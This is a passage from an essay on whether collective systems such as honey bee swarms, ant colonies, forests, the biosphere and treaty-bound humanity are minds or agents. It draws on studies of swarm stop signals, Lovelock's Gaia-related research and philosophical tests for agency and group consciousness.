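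A more practical test is whether treating a system as a mind has led anyone to a finding that other descriptions missed. Two complicated systems will nearly always resemble each other in some way, so a resemblance noticed afterwards is weak evidence. It is much stronger evidence if researchers used it to decide what to look for.

### Stop signals

Neuroscientists call the mutual suppression between rival groups of neurons cross-inhibition. Seeley et al. (2011) looked for it in honey bee swarms, citing its importance in brains. They already had a candidate in the "stop signal" of foraging bees, in which one bee butts a dancer with her head and vibrates for about a fifth of a second. A bee that has met an attacker at a flower patch does this to others dancing for the same patch. A single butt rarely has an immediate effect, but several make the dancer more likely to stop.

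The team gave two swarms a choice between two identical nest boxes. They painted scouts at one box pink and scouts at the other yellow, then recorded which scouts butted which dancers. While the swarms were still choosing, dancers received 213 of these stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

Once a swarm had chosen and its scouts had begun piping, the pattern disappeared, and dancers received 185 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own. Scouts now seemed to be stopping all dancing, which would help gather them at the cluster before the flight. In two more swarms, which had only one box to consider, 26 per cent of dancers received stop signals while the swarm was choosing, compared with 66 per cent in the swarms with two boxes.

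Here the comparison with brains came before the finding. A biologist who knew about stop signals in foraging might have looked for them in swarms anyway, but the comparison suggested checking whether scouts aimed the signals at their rivals.

A more specific prediction did worse. *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* had identified direct switching between sites as the way a swarm could match the best possible method. Seeley et al. found that most scouts who received stop signals gave up dancing and walked quietly over the cluster. Their equations also showed that a swarm relying on direct switching will stay split forever between two equal sites if scouts give up sites at even a tiny rate.

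Sceptics can add that a comparison may lead to a discovery without being true. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of steam engines by treating heat as a fluid that falls from hot to cold, though no such fluid exists. The swarm certainly shares a pattern of mutual suppression with a brain, but this pattern also occurs outside minds. According to *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025), cells use it to control their division, and robot swarms that use it are more cohesive than swarms that rely on direct switching.

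Goldstone and Theiner (2017), in *The Multiple Interactive Levels of Cognition (MILCS) perspective on group cognition*, see the breadth of such patterns as a point in favour of group minds. They describe cross-inhibition and evidence accumulation in the same terms within one person and across many, and argue that a group's cognition is still worth discussing when its members are intelligent. But these terms come from the study of networks, and they apply to a dividing cell as well as to a committee. A biologist could have found the bees' stop signals by thinking of the swarm as a network of rivals, without calling it a mind.

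### Breaking a tie

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed how stop signals could settle a tie between two equally good sites. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to the two sites, and U the share committed to neither. If both sites have quality v, the model without its random noise is

dA/dt = vU − A/v + vAU − σAB

with the same equation for B when A and B change places. The first term counts scouts that find the site for themselves, the second counts those that give it up, and the third counts recruits from dancing. The last term counts scouts that stop signals from the other side turn back into uncommitted ones, and σ is the strength of those signals.

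Subtracting the equation for B gives the equation for the lead that one site has over the other:

d(A − B)/dt = (vU − 1/v)(A − B)

The stop signals have dropped out, because they cost both sides the same number of scouts. They work indirectly, by increasing U. If U is greater than 1/v², any small lead grows until one site wins. If U is smaller than that, leads shrink and the swarm stays split. The value of σ at which a tie starts to break is therefore

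σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)²

for v greater than 1. It is about 3.6 for two sites of quality 2, and about 1.7 for two of quality 3. A swarm with σ at 3 would stay undecided between the two poorer sites but would soon settle at random on one of the two better ones.

If both sites are poor, the swarm does well to wait while its uncommitted scouts keep searching. In the team's simulations, a swarm split between two poor sites stayed split until a better third site turned up, then chose it. A swarm cannot wait indefinitely, since it lives on the honey it carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues point out that it could gradually increase its stop signalling, which would make a site of quality 2 acceptable once σ passed 3.6, but nobody has shown that swarms do this.

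The evidence from real swarms is weaker than the mathematics. Swarms on Appledore Island passed over four mediocre boxes for a better one found later, which fits the model, but the experiment came first, so it did not test a prediction. A direct test would remove the stop signals and see whether the swarm got stuck. Scientific American's *You Have a Hive Mind* describes this as nearly impossible, so the claim that stop signals prevent deadlock rests on models.

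The bee model has also been useful to people who study brains. In the drift diffusion model only the difference between two options matters, so choosing between two equally dim lights should take as long as choosing between two equally bright ones. The bee model implies that the choice should be faster when both options are better. Bose and colleagues describe data from people and monkeys that show this effect, both for the strength of a signal and for the size of a reward. Some psychologists found similar effects without using the bee model, but the model did suggest the result. This is the best evidence so far that comparing bee colonies with brains helps the study of both.

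Rupert would say that the equations describe only bees and their encounters. They do, and no scout knows that both sites are poor or decides to wait. But describing the swarm as waiting for a better site explains why the strength of the signals benefits the bees, which the equations alone do not explain. The same description would fit a swarm of robots with different rules. It assigns the swarm a goal, though, and whether the swarm has that goal or biologists only describe it that way is a question about agency.

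### A model swarm that behaves like a person in a laboratory

In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* (2018), Reina, Bose and colleagues tested a version of the same model against laws from psychophysics, the study of how the strength of a stimulus affects perception. The best known is Weber's law, by which the smallest difference a person can detect is a fixed fraction of the stimulus. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 105 would need a difference of 10 grams at 200.

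The simulated swarm behaved in much the same way. The smallest difference in quality that it could reliably detect grew in proportion to the average quality of the sites. Larger swarms detected smaller differences, about four times smaller with ten times as many bees. The swarm also chose faster between good sites than between poor ones, in line with Piéron's law, by which people respond faster to stronger stimuli.

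The simulated swarm matches the third law, Hick's, less closely. In the law's classic form, the time a person needs to decide grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so going from two options to four adds as much time as going from four to eight. In the swarm, each extra site multiplied the time by roughly the same factor, a much steeper rise. Reina and colleagues count this as agreement because the law makes time proportional to information, and they allow the information to grow exponentially with the number of options. With that allowance, the law would fit many different kinds of slowing.

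Reina and colleagues say that these predictions about real bees still need testing. The results from ants so far are not encouraging. An earlier study of rock ants looked for Weber's law and did not find it. The colonies that Sasaki and colleagues tested became faster, not slower, when they had a second nest to choose from. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) gave colonies pairs of nests that differed in one to three attributes. The attributes affected how well the colonies chose but not how long they took.

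Reina and colleagues suggest that rock ants differ from bees because their colonies often split between two similar nests and reunite later, which makes a poor first decision less harmful.

Even a successful test on bees would be weak evidence that a swarm is a mind. Slime moulds and other single-celled organisms obey Weber's law, and earlier modelling showed that any system that accumulates evidence faster when the stimulus is stronger will follow Piéron's law. So a swarm could follow both laws merely because it accumulates evidence.

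### Reading a planet's air

Lovelock worked with NASA in the 1960s on ways to look for life on Mars. Most of the proposed experiments would have tested the soil for microbes like those on Earth. In 1965 he suggested examining the air instead, since any living thing has to take materials from its surroundings and get rid of waste.

Earth's air contains both oxygen and methane, which destroy each other in sunlight through a chain of reactions. Methane lasts only about a decade in the air, so it must be constantly replaced, and microbes produce most of it. Chemists call such a mixture a disequilibrium. The air on Mars is nearly all carbon dioxide and has no such mixture. In 1967 Lovelock and the philosopher Dian Hitchcock argued from this that Mars was probably lifeless. The two Viking spacecraft that landed in 1976 found no convincing sign of life.

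This was a real prediction, and astronomers now plan to look for oxygen and methane together on planets around other stars. In 2016 Joshua Krissansen-Totton and two colleagues calculated how much energy each atmosphere in the Solar System would release if its chemicals reacted until they reached equilibrium. When they counted only gases, Mars was further from equilibrium than Earth, because sunlight keeps splitting its carbon dioxide. Earth stood out only when they included the ocean, where nitrogen, oxygen and water would slowly turn into dissolved nitrate without life. Astronomers therefore have to ask which gases are out of balance and whether anything lifeless could keep them that way.

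The method does not depend on the planet having a mind, or even on life regulating it. The idea of regulation came later, when Lovelock began to wonder how such an unstable mixture had stayed roughly the same for so long.

### Plankton and clouds

The idea that the planet regulates itself did lead Lovelock to look for a sulphur compound made by marine organisms. Rivers wash sulphur into the sea, and some of it must return to the land through the air. Chemists had assumed that it travelled as hydrogen sulphide. On a voyage across the Atlantic in 1971 and 1972, Lovelock found dimethyl sulphide, a gas that comes from plankton, in the sea all along the route.

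In 1987 James Lovelock and three atmospheric scientists, Robert Charlson, Meinrat Andreae and Stephen Warren, proposed in *Nature* that the gas dimethyl sulphide helps to control the climate. In the air it turns into sulphate, which forms tiny particles that cloud droplets can grow on. With more particles, the same water is divided among more and smaller droplets. Doubling the number of droplets increases their total surface area by about 26 per cent, because the area grows with the cube root of the number, so the cloud reflects more sunlight. If plankton release more of the gas when the sea is warmer or sunnier, the brighter clouds will cool the sea. The four scientists estimated that roughly twice as many particles would be needed to offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

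Researchers spent the next two decades checking each link. In 2011 Patricia Quinn and Timothy Bates, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, reviewed the results in *Nature* and concluded that it was time to retire the hypothesis. Bursting bubbles throw up salt and organic matter that provide many of the particles once thought to come from plankton. New sulphate particles usually form above the lowest layer of air over the ocean, and may come down far from the plankton that supplied the gas. Clouds also respond to extra particles in more complicated ways than the hypothesis assumed.

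Few researchers now defend the idea that plankton regulate the planet's temperature by releasing dimethyl sulfide, but the gas does supply many of the cloud-forming particles in the clean summer air over the Southern Ocean. In 2020 chemists reported a major product of its breakdown that earlier climate models had left out. Models still differ on whether warming will increase or reduce the amount that plankton release. Lovelock came to think that the plankton's response could add to warming, because warm surface water mixes less with the nutrient-rich water below and so feeds fewer plankton.

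The hypothesis was useful even though its main claim has fared badly, because it gave chemists, biologists and cloud physicists a loop to test one link at a time. Every link involved temperature, gas or particles, and the regulation it proposed, like Daisyworld's, needed no mind. Biologists learned which bees to watch in a swarm by comparing it with a brain, but nobody has yet named a planetary mechanism that researchers found because they thought of the Earth as a mind.

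## What makes a scattered system an agent

Whether a swarm that waits for a better site has a goal depends on whether it is an agent, a system that pursues goals based on how it represents its surroundings. Philosophers and biologists have proposed various tests for agency, five of which are relevant to systems made of scattered parts. These tests come from different traditions and give different results even for a thermostat.

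### Dennett's intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks we can find out whether a system is an agent by trying to predict what it will do. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) starts from the ways people predict ordinary things. A cook uses physics to predict what will happen to a pot left on the stove. Someone setting an alarm clock ignores the physics and assumes the clock will do what it was designed to do. For people and animals, a method Dennett calls the intentional stance usually works better. The observer treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to want and what it ought to believe given what it has been exposed to, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs.

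The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement we make without crediting us with beliefs, so our beliefs might exist only from the point of view of less clever observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors through countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, all with the same effect on the market. The Martians would calculate each movement without noticing that they all place the same order.

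A house-hunting ant colony shows a pattern of this kind. If a biologist knows that a colony of rock ants has lost its nest, that one dark nest and one light one are nearby, and that rock ants prefer the dark, she can predict that the colony will move into the dark nest. She can do this without knowing which ant will go where, and a vast number of different sequences of ant movements would lead to the same outcome.

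The problem with predicting a thing's behaviour from its supposed beliefs and desires is that the method works, to some extent, on almost anything. Dennett imagines a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will not move. He excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs to it teaches us nothing we did not already know. But he includes thermostats, as well as clams, which will not relax their shells until they are "convinced" that the danger has passed.

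### List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed their test for organized groups of people. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as a system that has states representing how its surroundings are and how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on its surroundings accordingly. As functionalists do, he identifies these states by their function. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit treat the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, and argue that companies, universities, churches and governments can meet them.

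Many groups are not agents. People who are in a supermarket at the same moment have no common organization that could hold a belief or a goal. Two people carrying a piano downstairs do act together, but each holds the intention individually, and the pair has no beliefs or desires of its own. List calls this joint action and distinguishes it from group agency, which requires the group as a whole to have a single centre of belief and desire.

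List thinks group agents are real because economists' best theories of how firms behave treat each firm as an agent, and we should provisionally accept the things our best theories refer to. Rupert, who thinks group states add nothing to explanations, would deny that economists need to take the agency of firms literally.

List and Pettit's better-known argument begins with a court. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit describes three judges who must decide whether to order a retrial. The law requires one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence, or if the police forced the defendant to confess. The judges vote as follows:

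| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes are not, because a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial and a majority still favors a retrial. The court will grant the retrial if it votes only on the outcome, but refuse it if it votes on the two grounds and then draws the conclusion. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), the legal scholars whose earlier work supplied the example, call this the doctrinal paradox and point out that the court's choice of voting procedure then decides the case.

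They also say that the choice makes no difference in most cases. Suppose three judges make up their minds independently, and each is equally likely to hold any of the four consistent combinations of views on the two grounds. The court then has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely sets of views. The paradox arises only when one judge accepts the first ground alone, another accepts the second alone and the third accepts neither. This happens in six of the 64 sets, or about 9 per cent.

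The court can also contradict itself under rules other than majority voting. Suppose it required unanimity for every "yes", and Judge C changed sides and agreed with Judge A on everything. All three judges would then favour a retrial, but they would not be unanimous on either ground for one.

A group can avoid this by voting on the grounds and accepting whatever follows from them. But then its decision on the retrial cannot be worked out from its members' views on the retrial alone. Imagine a second court like the one above, except that Judge B agrees with Judge A that there was inadmissible evidence and no forced confession. In both courts, two judges favour a retrial and one opposes it. The second court orders the retrial because a majority accepts the first ground, while the first court refuses it.

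In *Group agency and supervenience*, List and Pettit conclude that a rational group's judgment on one question cannot in general depend only on its members' judgments on that question. It has to depend on their whole sets of judgments across many connected questions. The court's view still comes entirely from its judges, but the court can hold a view that most of them reject.

Flanagan (2017) thinks this argument relies on an unstated premise, that a group's intention need not follow from its members' attitudes by a fixed rule such as majority. Flanagan rejects the premise and concludes that group agency, unlike individual agency, isn't rational. On this view, the first court contradicts itself. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes looking for an answer in how US Supreme Court decisions influence later cases. Sometimes the court's stated reasoning includes a premise that only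 a minority of its judges accepted. If later cases give that premise as much weight as reasoning that a majority accepted, the court seems to have a mind of its own. If they give it less, the court has no mind beyond those of its members.

The paradox alone doesn't make a group an agent, since three strangers answering a survey could produce the same votes. List and Pettit care whether the group has a way to resolve the contradiction and sticks to the result. An ant colony has nothing like a premise or a conclusion, so this argument cannot show that a colony is an agent. The nearest equivalent is a simulation by Robinson and colleagues, which found that a colony can pick the better of two nests although no ant compares them.

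### The thermostat problem

List accepts that a thermostat might pass his test for agency in a very basic sense. It has a state that tracks the temperature, a state that stands for the target, and a way of turning on the heating. He adds that we gain little by describing it as an agent, because there is a simpler mechanical explanation.

Dennett accepts the thermostat more readily. He says its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, because the same device, wired to different equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Engineers could give it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition would make it harder to use the device for anything except keeping rooms warm, and more natural to say that it has beliefs about heat. He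 sees no "magic moment" at which a real representation of the world appears.

The British philosopher Jonathan Bennett mostly agrees with Dennett but proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and wants only if doing so brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one rule linking one stimulus to one movement covers everything it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. But another animal might get food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that the animal could get food and did something likely to get it.

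The thermostat fails Bennett's condition because "when the room is too cold, it closes the switch" covers its whole behaviour. A house-hunting colony meets the condition better. It may find a nest early or late, recruit quickly or slowly, or split between two sites and reunite, but these episodes all end with the colony in a good home. Bennett allows that the condition is a matter of degree, so we cannot use it to say exactly where agents begin, but we can use it to look for varied behaviour that leads to the same result.

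### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

A different tradition starts from living things and studies how an agent comes to exist. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set three conditions for agency, each of which excludes something the other two would allow.

Individuality means that a system separates itself from its surroundings. A cell does this through chemistry that keeps rebuilding its parts and the membrane around them, so it is a unit whether or not anyone groups its parts together. Gas in a bottle is not an individual in this sense, because only the bottle holds it together. A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them.

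Asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Everything exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, so exchange is not enough. Nor can the amount of energy settle it, because a gliding bird spends very little and is still flying somewhere. Barandiaran and colleagues express the idea in three equations, simplified here:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and p is a condition that governs how they affect each other. The first two lines treat the system and its environment alike. The third is one-sided, because at certain moments the system changes p and the environment typically does not. A diver in mid-air moves much like a person who has fallen off a cliff, but the diver's own muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling.

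Norms are standards that the system can meet or fail to meet. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an attempt at anything, so it can't succeed or fail. The law of gravity isn't a norm for a planet, because the planet can't fail to obey it. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that the simplest norms come from what the system needs to keep going, as when a bacterium must find sugar or die.

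A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions, because it is an individual, it does the swimming, and the food is good for it. A kitten warmed by its mother meets only two. It is an individual and the warmth is good for it, but the mother does the warming. A thermostat is not an agent, since a factory made it, its owner chose the target temperature, and it loses nothing if the house freezes. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, later described the difference as goals taking the place of equilibria. That rules out a mug of tea, which reaches the temperature of the room without aiming at it.

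The definition does not require an agent to be alive, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow that the processes that sustain one another might be social habits as well as chemical reactions. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk uses it to ask whether groups of people can be agents, preferring it to definitions based on intention. Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work. They also admit a technical weakness, which is that the modeller often chooses whether a quantity counts as a condition of the exchange (p) or as part of the environment (E), so two modellers could disagree about whether the same system is the active party.

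### Where the biosphere ends

This weakness matters most for the biosphere, because it is hard to say what the biosphere acts on. Barandiaran and colleagues count a process as part of a system if it depends on at least one other process in the network and helps to keep at least one other going. A plant depends on sunlight, but sunlight is not part of the plant because the Sun does not depend on it.

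Applied to the Earth, the rule counts much of the environment as part of the system. Photosynthesis keeps oxygen in the air, and animals and many microbes depend on it, so that oxygen belongs to the system as much as a bear does. Soil belongs for the same reason. Rock weathering is a doubtful case, since plants and microbes speed it up but it would continue on a dead planet. The more life controls its surroundings, the more of them the rule counts as part of the system, and the less remains outside for the system to act on. Sunlight and the heat of the Earth's interior remain outside, but life has almost no effect on either.

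A defender could answer that life changes how much sunlight the Earth absorbs without changing the Sun. In Daisyworld the daisies do this by altering the planet's albedo, which would take the place of p in the equations. But ice also changes a planet's albedo, and nobody calls an ice sheet an agent. The difference is that spreading ice makes the cold worse, while the daisies' response helps keep the daisies alive. So the case for asymmetry depends on showing that life's influence helps sustain life, which Gaia's critics doubt is true of the real Earth.

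Someone could instead draw the line around living things alone, leaving the air, sea and rock outside. Life then has plenty to act on, but the air and sea act on life just as strongly. Plankton take phosphorus out of seawater, and a shortage of phosphorus then stops plankton from growing. This boundary also threatens individuality, because a whale and a pine forest affect each other only through the air and water, and without those links living things no longer form a single network. Barandiaran and colleagues raise the general problem when they ask whether features of the environment that depend on an agent, as a pond depends on the beaver that dammed it, should count as part of the agent.

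The biosphere has a stronger claim to norms than to purpose, because Barandiaran and colleagues ask only what a system needs now, whereas Hermida and Okasha asked why its regulation arose or lasted. Life on Earth would end without certain conditions, but the norm they set is very loose. Ice has covered nearly the whole planet more than once, and some life survived each time, so the biosphere has never yet failed to meet the norm.

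### Levin's cognitive light cone

The American biologist Michael Levin classifies agents by the size of their goals. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) defines a system's "cognitive light cone" as the scale, in space and time, of the largest goal it can pursue. The term comes from physics, where a light cone contains every event that a given event could affect. A bacterium pursues sugar within a tiny distance over a few minutes. A person can work towards stable food prices in the next century, a goal that covers the planet and extends beyond the person's own life. Reach in space and reach in time need not grow together. A honey bee finds its way over a large area but seems to look only a short time ahead.

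The idea is appealing for scattered systems because a group may have larger goals than its members. Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a newt's kidney tubule, whose wall is normally a ring of eight to ten cells. When experimenters enlarge the cells by giving them extra copies of their genes, fewer cells form the ring, and when the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself to form the tube. The group reaches the same shape by different means, although no cell has a plan of the kidney.

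Pezzulo and Levin put the target of a simple regulator at the bottom of the scale, so a thermostat has a light cone about the size of a room. Rock weathering is a problem for this scale because it brings a whole planet back towards an earlier temperature over hundreds of thousands of years. If that temperature counts as a goal, rock weathering has a larger light cone than any human.

A test for agency should require more than a return to a set value. Pezzulo and Levin define intelligence as reaching a fixed goal by variable means, a definition they attribute to the psychologist William James. An experimenter can test for this by blocking one route and seeing whether the system finds another. Newt kidneys pass this test. Nobody has shown that the Earth would reach the same temperature by another route if weathering stopped.

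*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Levin co-authored, describes the wider dispute between researchers who see cognition as a matter of degree, running from single cells to people, and those who think it begins only with certain structures, such as a nervous system. The second group warns that a looser definition could cover anything that organizes itself or responds. Levin and his co-authors treat this as a matter for experiment, in which researchers try the methods of behavioural science on unfamiliar systems and see where they are useful in practice. This policy is sensible, but it means the light cone can be used to compare agents but not to find out whether something is one.

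### Active inference and the statistical boundary

The British neuroscientist Karl Friston has tried to define the edge of an agent mathematically. He uses a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. Let i stand for what is inside the system, e for what is outside and b for the boundary. The boundary is a Markov blanket if

p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) p(e | b)

This means that once you know the state of the boundary, learning the state of the inside gives you no more information about the outside. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a man in a windowless office learns about the weather only from his colleagues' coats. The coats are wet on 90 per cent of rainy days and 10 per cent of dry ones. He takes an umbrella to lunch on 80 per cent of days when the coats are wet and 20 per cent of days when they are dry. If you see him with an umbrella, the chance that it is raining rises from 50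 to 74 per cent. But if you know the coats are wet, the chance is 90 per cent whether he takes the umbrella or not.

Friston divides a system's boundary into senses, through which the outside affects the inside, and actions, through which the inside affects the outside. In his account, called active inference, a system that maintains itself behaves as if it had a model of its surroundings, updating the model to fit what it senses and acting to make its expectations come true. For example, a person whose body "expects" to be at 37 degrees puts on a coat when cold. A thermostat also fits this description. Its sensor and switch separate the circuit from the room, and it acts as if it expected the room to be at 20 degrees.

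Friedman, Tschantz and colleagues (2021) applied active inference to ants in *Active Inferants*. Each simulated ant can detect the strength of a scent trail only on its own grid square and the eight squares around it. It expects strong scent and tends to make the moves whose likely results best fit that expectation. An ant that finds food lays scent on the way home. The food lay at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze and changed arms every 500 steps. Colonies of 10 to 70 ants found it, and after it moved, the trail gradually shifted to the other arm. When the ants had no preference for strong scent, the trail did not shift in this way.

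The result is limited evidence about whether the colony is an agent, because the model describes how each ant decides and does not model the colony separately. Friedman and colleagues say they use active inference as a tool for calculation and do not claim it describes what ants are really doing. They do cite other biologists who treat the colony itself as weighing evidence and call it a "Bayesian superorganism".

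For a single ant, the scent trail is part of the surroundings. But the trail stores the route to the food, which no ant remembers, so there is a good case for counting it as part of the colony. A modeller has to decide which system to model before locating its Markov blanket, the statistical boundary between the system and its surroundings. Friston's critics add that a boundary in a statistical model need not correspond to a boundary in the world.

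### The tests applied to four systems

Applying the tests to four systems shows how far the tests agree. The ant colony is a colony of rock ants searching for a new nest. "Humanity" means people acting together through treaties between states. An asterisk marks a disputed entry.

| Test | Ant colony | Forest | Biosphere | Humanity through treaties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | Passes: it predicts which nest the colony will choose | Fails: the growth of each species predicts as much | Fails: known feedbacks predict as much | Mixed*: it works for ozone but poorly for carbon dioxide |
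| List and Pettit | Possibly passes*: numbers at a nest may act as a belief | Fails: no known state depicts the forest's surroundings | Probably fails*: oxygen may or may not be a signal to the whole | Mostly fails*: states act jointly, with few shared decisions |
| Individuality, asymmetry, norms | Passes: members depend on one another, and the colony can fail | Probably fails*: many of its species can live elsewhere | Unclear*: it has no agreed edge | Unclear*: the states would survive without the treaties |
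| Cognitive light cone | Small: metres and days | None, or a century*: regrowth may or may not be a goal | None, or the whole planet*: stability may or may not be a goal | The planet and a century*: the goal may belong only to individuals |
| Active inference | Passes*: trails may lie inside or outside | Unclear*: nobody has agreed on a boundary | Passes*: if air and ocean form the boundary | Unclear*: a state has a clearer boundary than humanity |

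The ant colony has the strongest claim to be an agent. Under List and Pettit's test, the number of ants at a nest functions roughly as a belief about the nest's quality, though philosophers who think a belief must be about something in its own right will dispute this. The colony's claim is stronger under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. The queen lays the eggs, the workers feed the queen and the young, and neither can keep the colony going alone. The colony also controls how much it forages, and it can get this wrong. Friedman and colleagues note that colonies that forage too little, or so much that they risk drying out or meeting predators, soon fail.

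A rock ant colony has a small cognitive light cone because the largest goal it has been shown to pursue is finding a home or food. Natural selection may have favoured colonies for choosing nests that will still be safe next year, but that does not mean next year's safety is one of the colony's goals.

A forest is probably not an agent, though it contains many. Dennett's method works on single plants, and he advises gardeners in places with late spring storms to choose apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring". Nobody has found a prediction that requires treating a whole forest as an agent. The best candidate for a belief would be a memory stored in the links between species, as in the simulation by Power and colleagues, but biologists have not yet found one in a real forest. Most trees need fungi, and the fungi need the trees' sugar. But a Douglas fir can grow in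 a plantation with few of its usual neighbours, so the parts of a forest depend on one another much less than a queen and her workers do. People who think trees exchange warnings through their fungi would consider the forest more of an agent. After a fire, a forest may grow back towards its earlier state over a century or more. If that is a goal, its light cone is much longer than the colony's, though the same regrowth would follow if each tree grew where it could.

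The intentional stance leads to wrong predictions about the biosphere. A rational agent that wanted a comfortable planet would not have let it freeze over. The entry under List and Pettit is in dispute because Frank and colleagues hold that a change in oxygen has meaning for the biosphere as well as for the organisms in it. If they are right, oxygen might function partly as a belief, but the biosphere would still need something that functioned as a desire. Their account of planetary intelligence relies on self-maintenance, which resembles Barandiaran and colleagues' first condition and has the same difficulty about the system's edge.

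Friston and three colleagues applied active inference to the biosphere in 2020. They treated the metabolism of living things as the inside of the system, the sunlight reaching the surface as the outside, and changes in the greenhouse effect, albedo and ocean temperature as the boundary. This avoids having to decide whether the air belongs to life or to its surroundings. But it assumes that living things respond to the planet's temperature in ways that keep it steady, which is what supporters of the Gaia hypothesis have to show.

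Treaties look more promising, because people do have beliefs and goals about the whole planet. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and anyone who assumed that humanity wanted to keep the layer would have predicted the result fairly well. The same reasoning would have predicted that carbon dioxide emissions would fall rapidly after governments accepted that the gas was warming the planet, but they did not.

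The Paris Agreement of 2015 has a very large light cone if judged by its stated goal, which is to limit warming for the whole planet. But Pezzulo and Levin's example of food prices shows that one person can have a goal that large, so the treaty's goal may belong to the diplomats and their governments rather than to humanity. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, humanity does act on its surroundings, since it changes the air, but a treaty does not sustain its members as a colony sustains its ants.

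Most treaties are closer to carrying a piano than to forming a company, because each state keeps its own aims and can usually withdraw. The Paris Agreement lets every country set its own target. But under the Montreal Protocol, if members cannot all agree, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the decision binds the countries that voted against it. A body with this power could face the judges' problem. Suppose three countries agreed that they would ban a chemical only if it was harmful and had a good substitute, then voted by simple majority on the harm, the substitute and the ban. If one country voted yes to everything, another doubted only the substitute and the third doubted only the harm, a majority would agree that the chemical was harmful and a majority would agree that it had a good substitute, but a majority would vote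 against the ban.

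## Whether a group could be conscious

A country or a colony might pass every test for agency and still feel nothing. List separates two meanings of "conscious". The first is awareness, which is having information and being able to use it, and he thinks groups clearly have that. The FBI, for example, can be aware of a fact in an investigation. His university also has something like sleep, since its offices close for the vacation and respond only to emergencies. The second is experience, or phenomenal consciousness, such as seeing the red of a ripe tomato. List argues that a full account of how a system works would still not explain why it has experiences. He also reports a survey in which people credited groups with intentions much more readily than with feelings, though a later study suggests that this depends partly on culture.

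Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with List, defends a kind of group consciousness in "Consciousness Incorporated" (2018), but he wants one that is not too "challenging and mysterious". The American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), could not quite tell whether Pettit's kind includes experience. If Pettit means only awareness, List would not object. Schwitzgebel uses "consciousness" to mean experience, and he has made the boldest case that a group could have it.

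### From rabbits to the United States

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, starts from things that he thinks most philosophers already believe. By materialism he means the view that people have experiences because the matter in them has the right organization. His argument runs as follows:

1. Rabbits are conscious, since their brains and bodies are a lot like ours.
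2. Naturally evolved aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious too, however strange they were inside.
3. Such aliens could have bodies in scattered pieces, or brains consisting of smaller animals. So a thing can be conscious even if it has gaps between its parts or has animals as parts.
4. Since rabbits are conscious, a scattered being could be conscious without being clever.
5. The United States, as a scattered thing with people among its parts, has the features that materialists point to when they explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as much as a rabbit does.
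6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, and has experiences over and above those of its people.

Two invented species support the third step. The supersquid keeps most of its brain in its thousand tentacles, which exchange signals by light. It can detach them and send them across the sea without interrupting its thoughts, and it writes philosophy and can pass for a human in conversation. The Antarean antheads look like woolly mammoths, make excellent company and love Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons, and no single insect understands anything of Shakespeare. Schwitzgebel thinks only prejudice would lead us to deny that these creatures are conscious, and he calls this prejudice "contiguism", by analogy with racism.

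In the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares the number of connections in a human brain with the number between people in the United States. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the country has 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴ connections. Most of that light never affects what anyone does, but he replies that much the same is true of signals between neurons.

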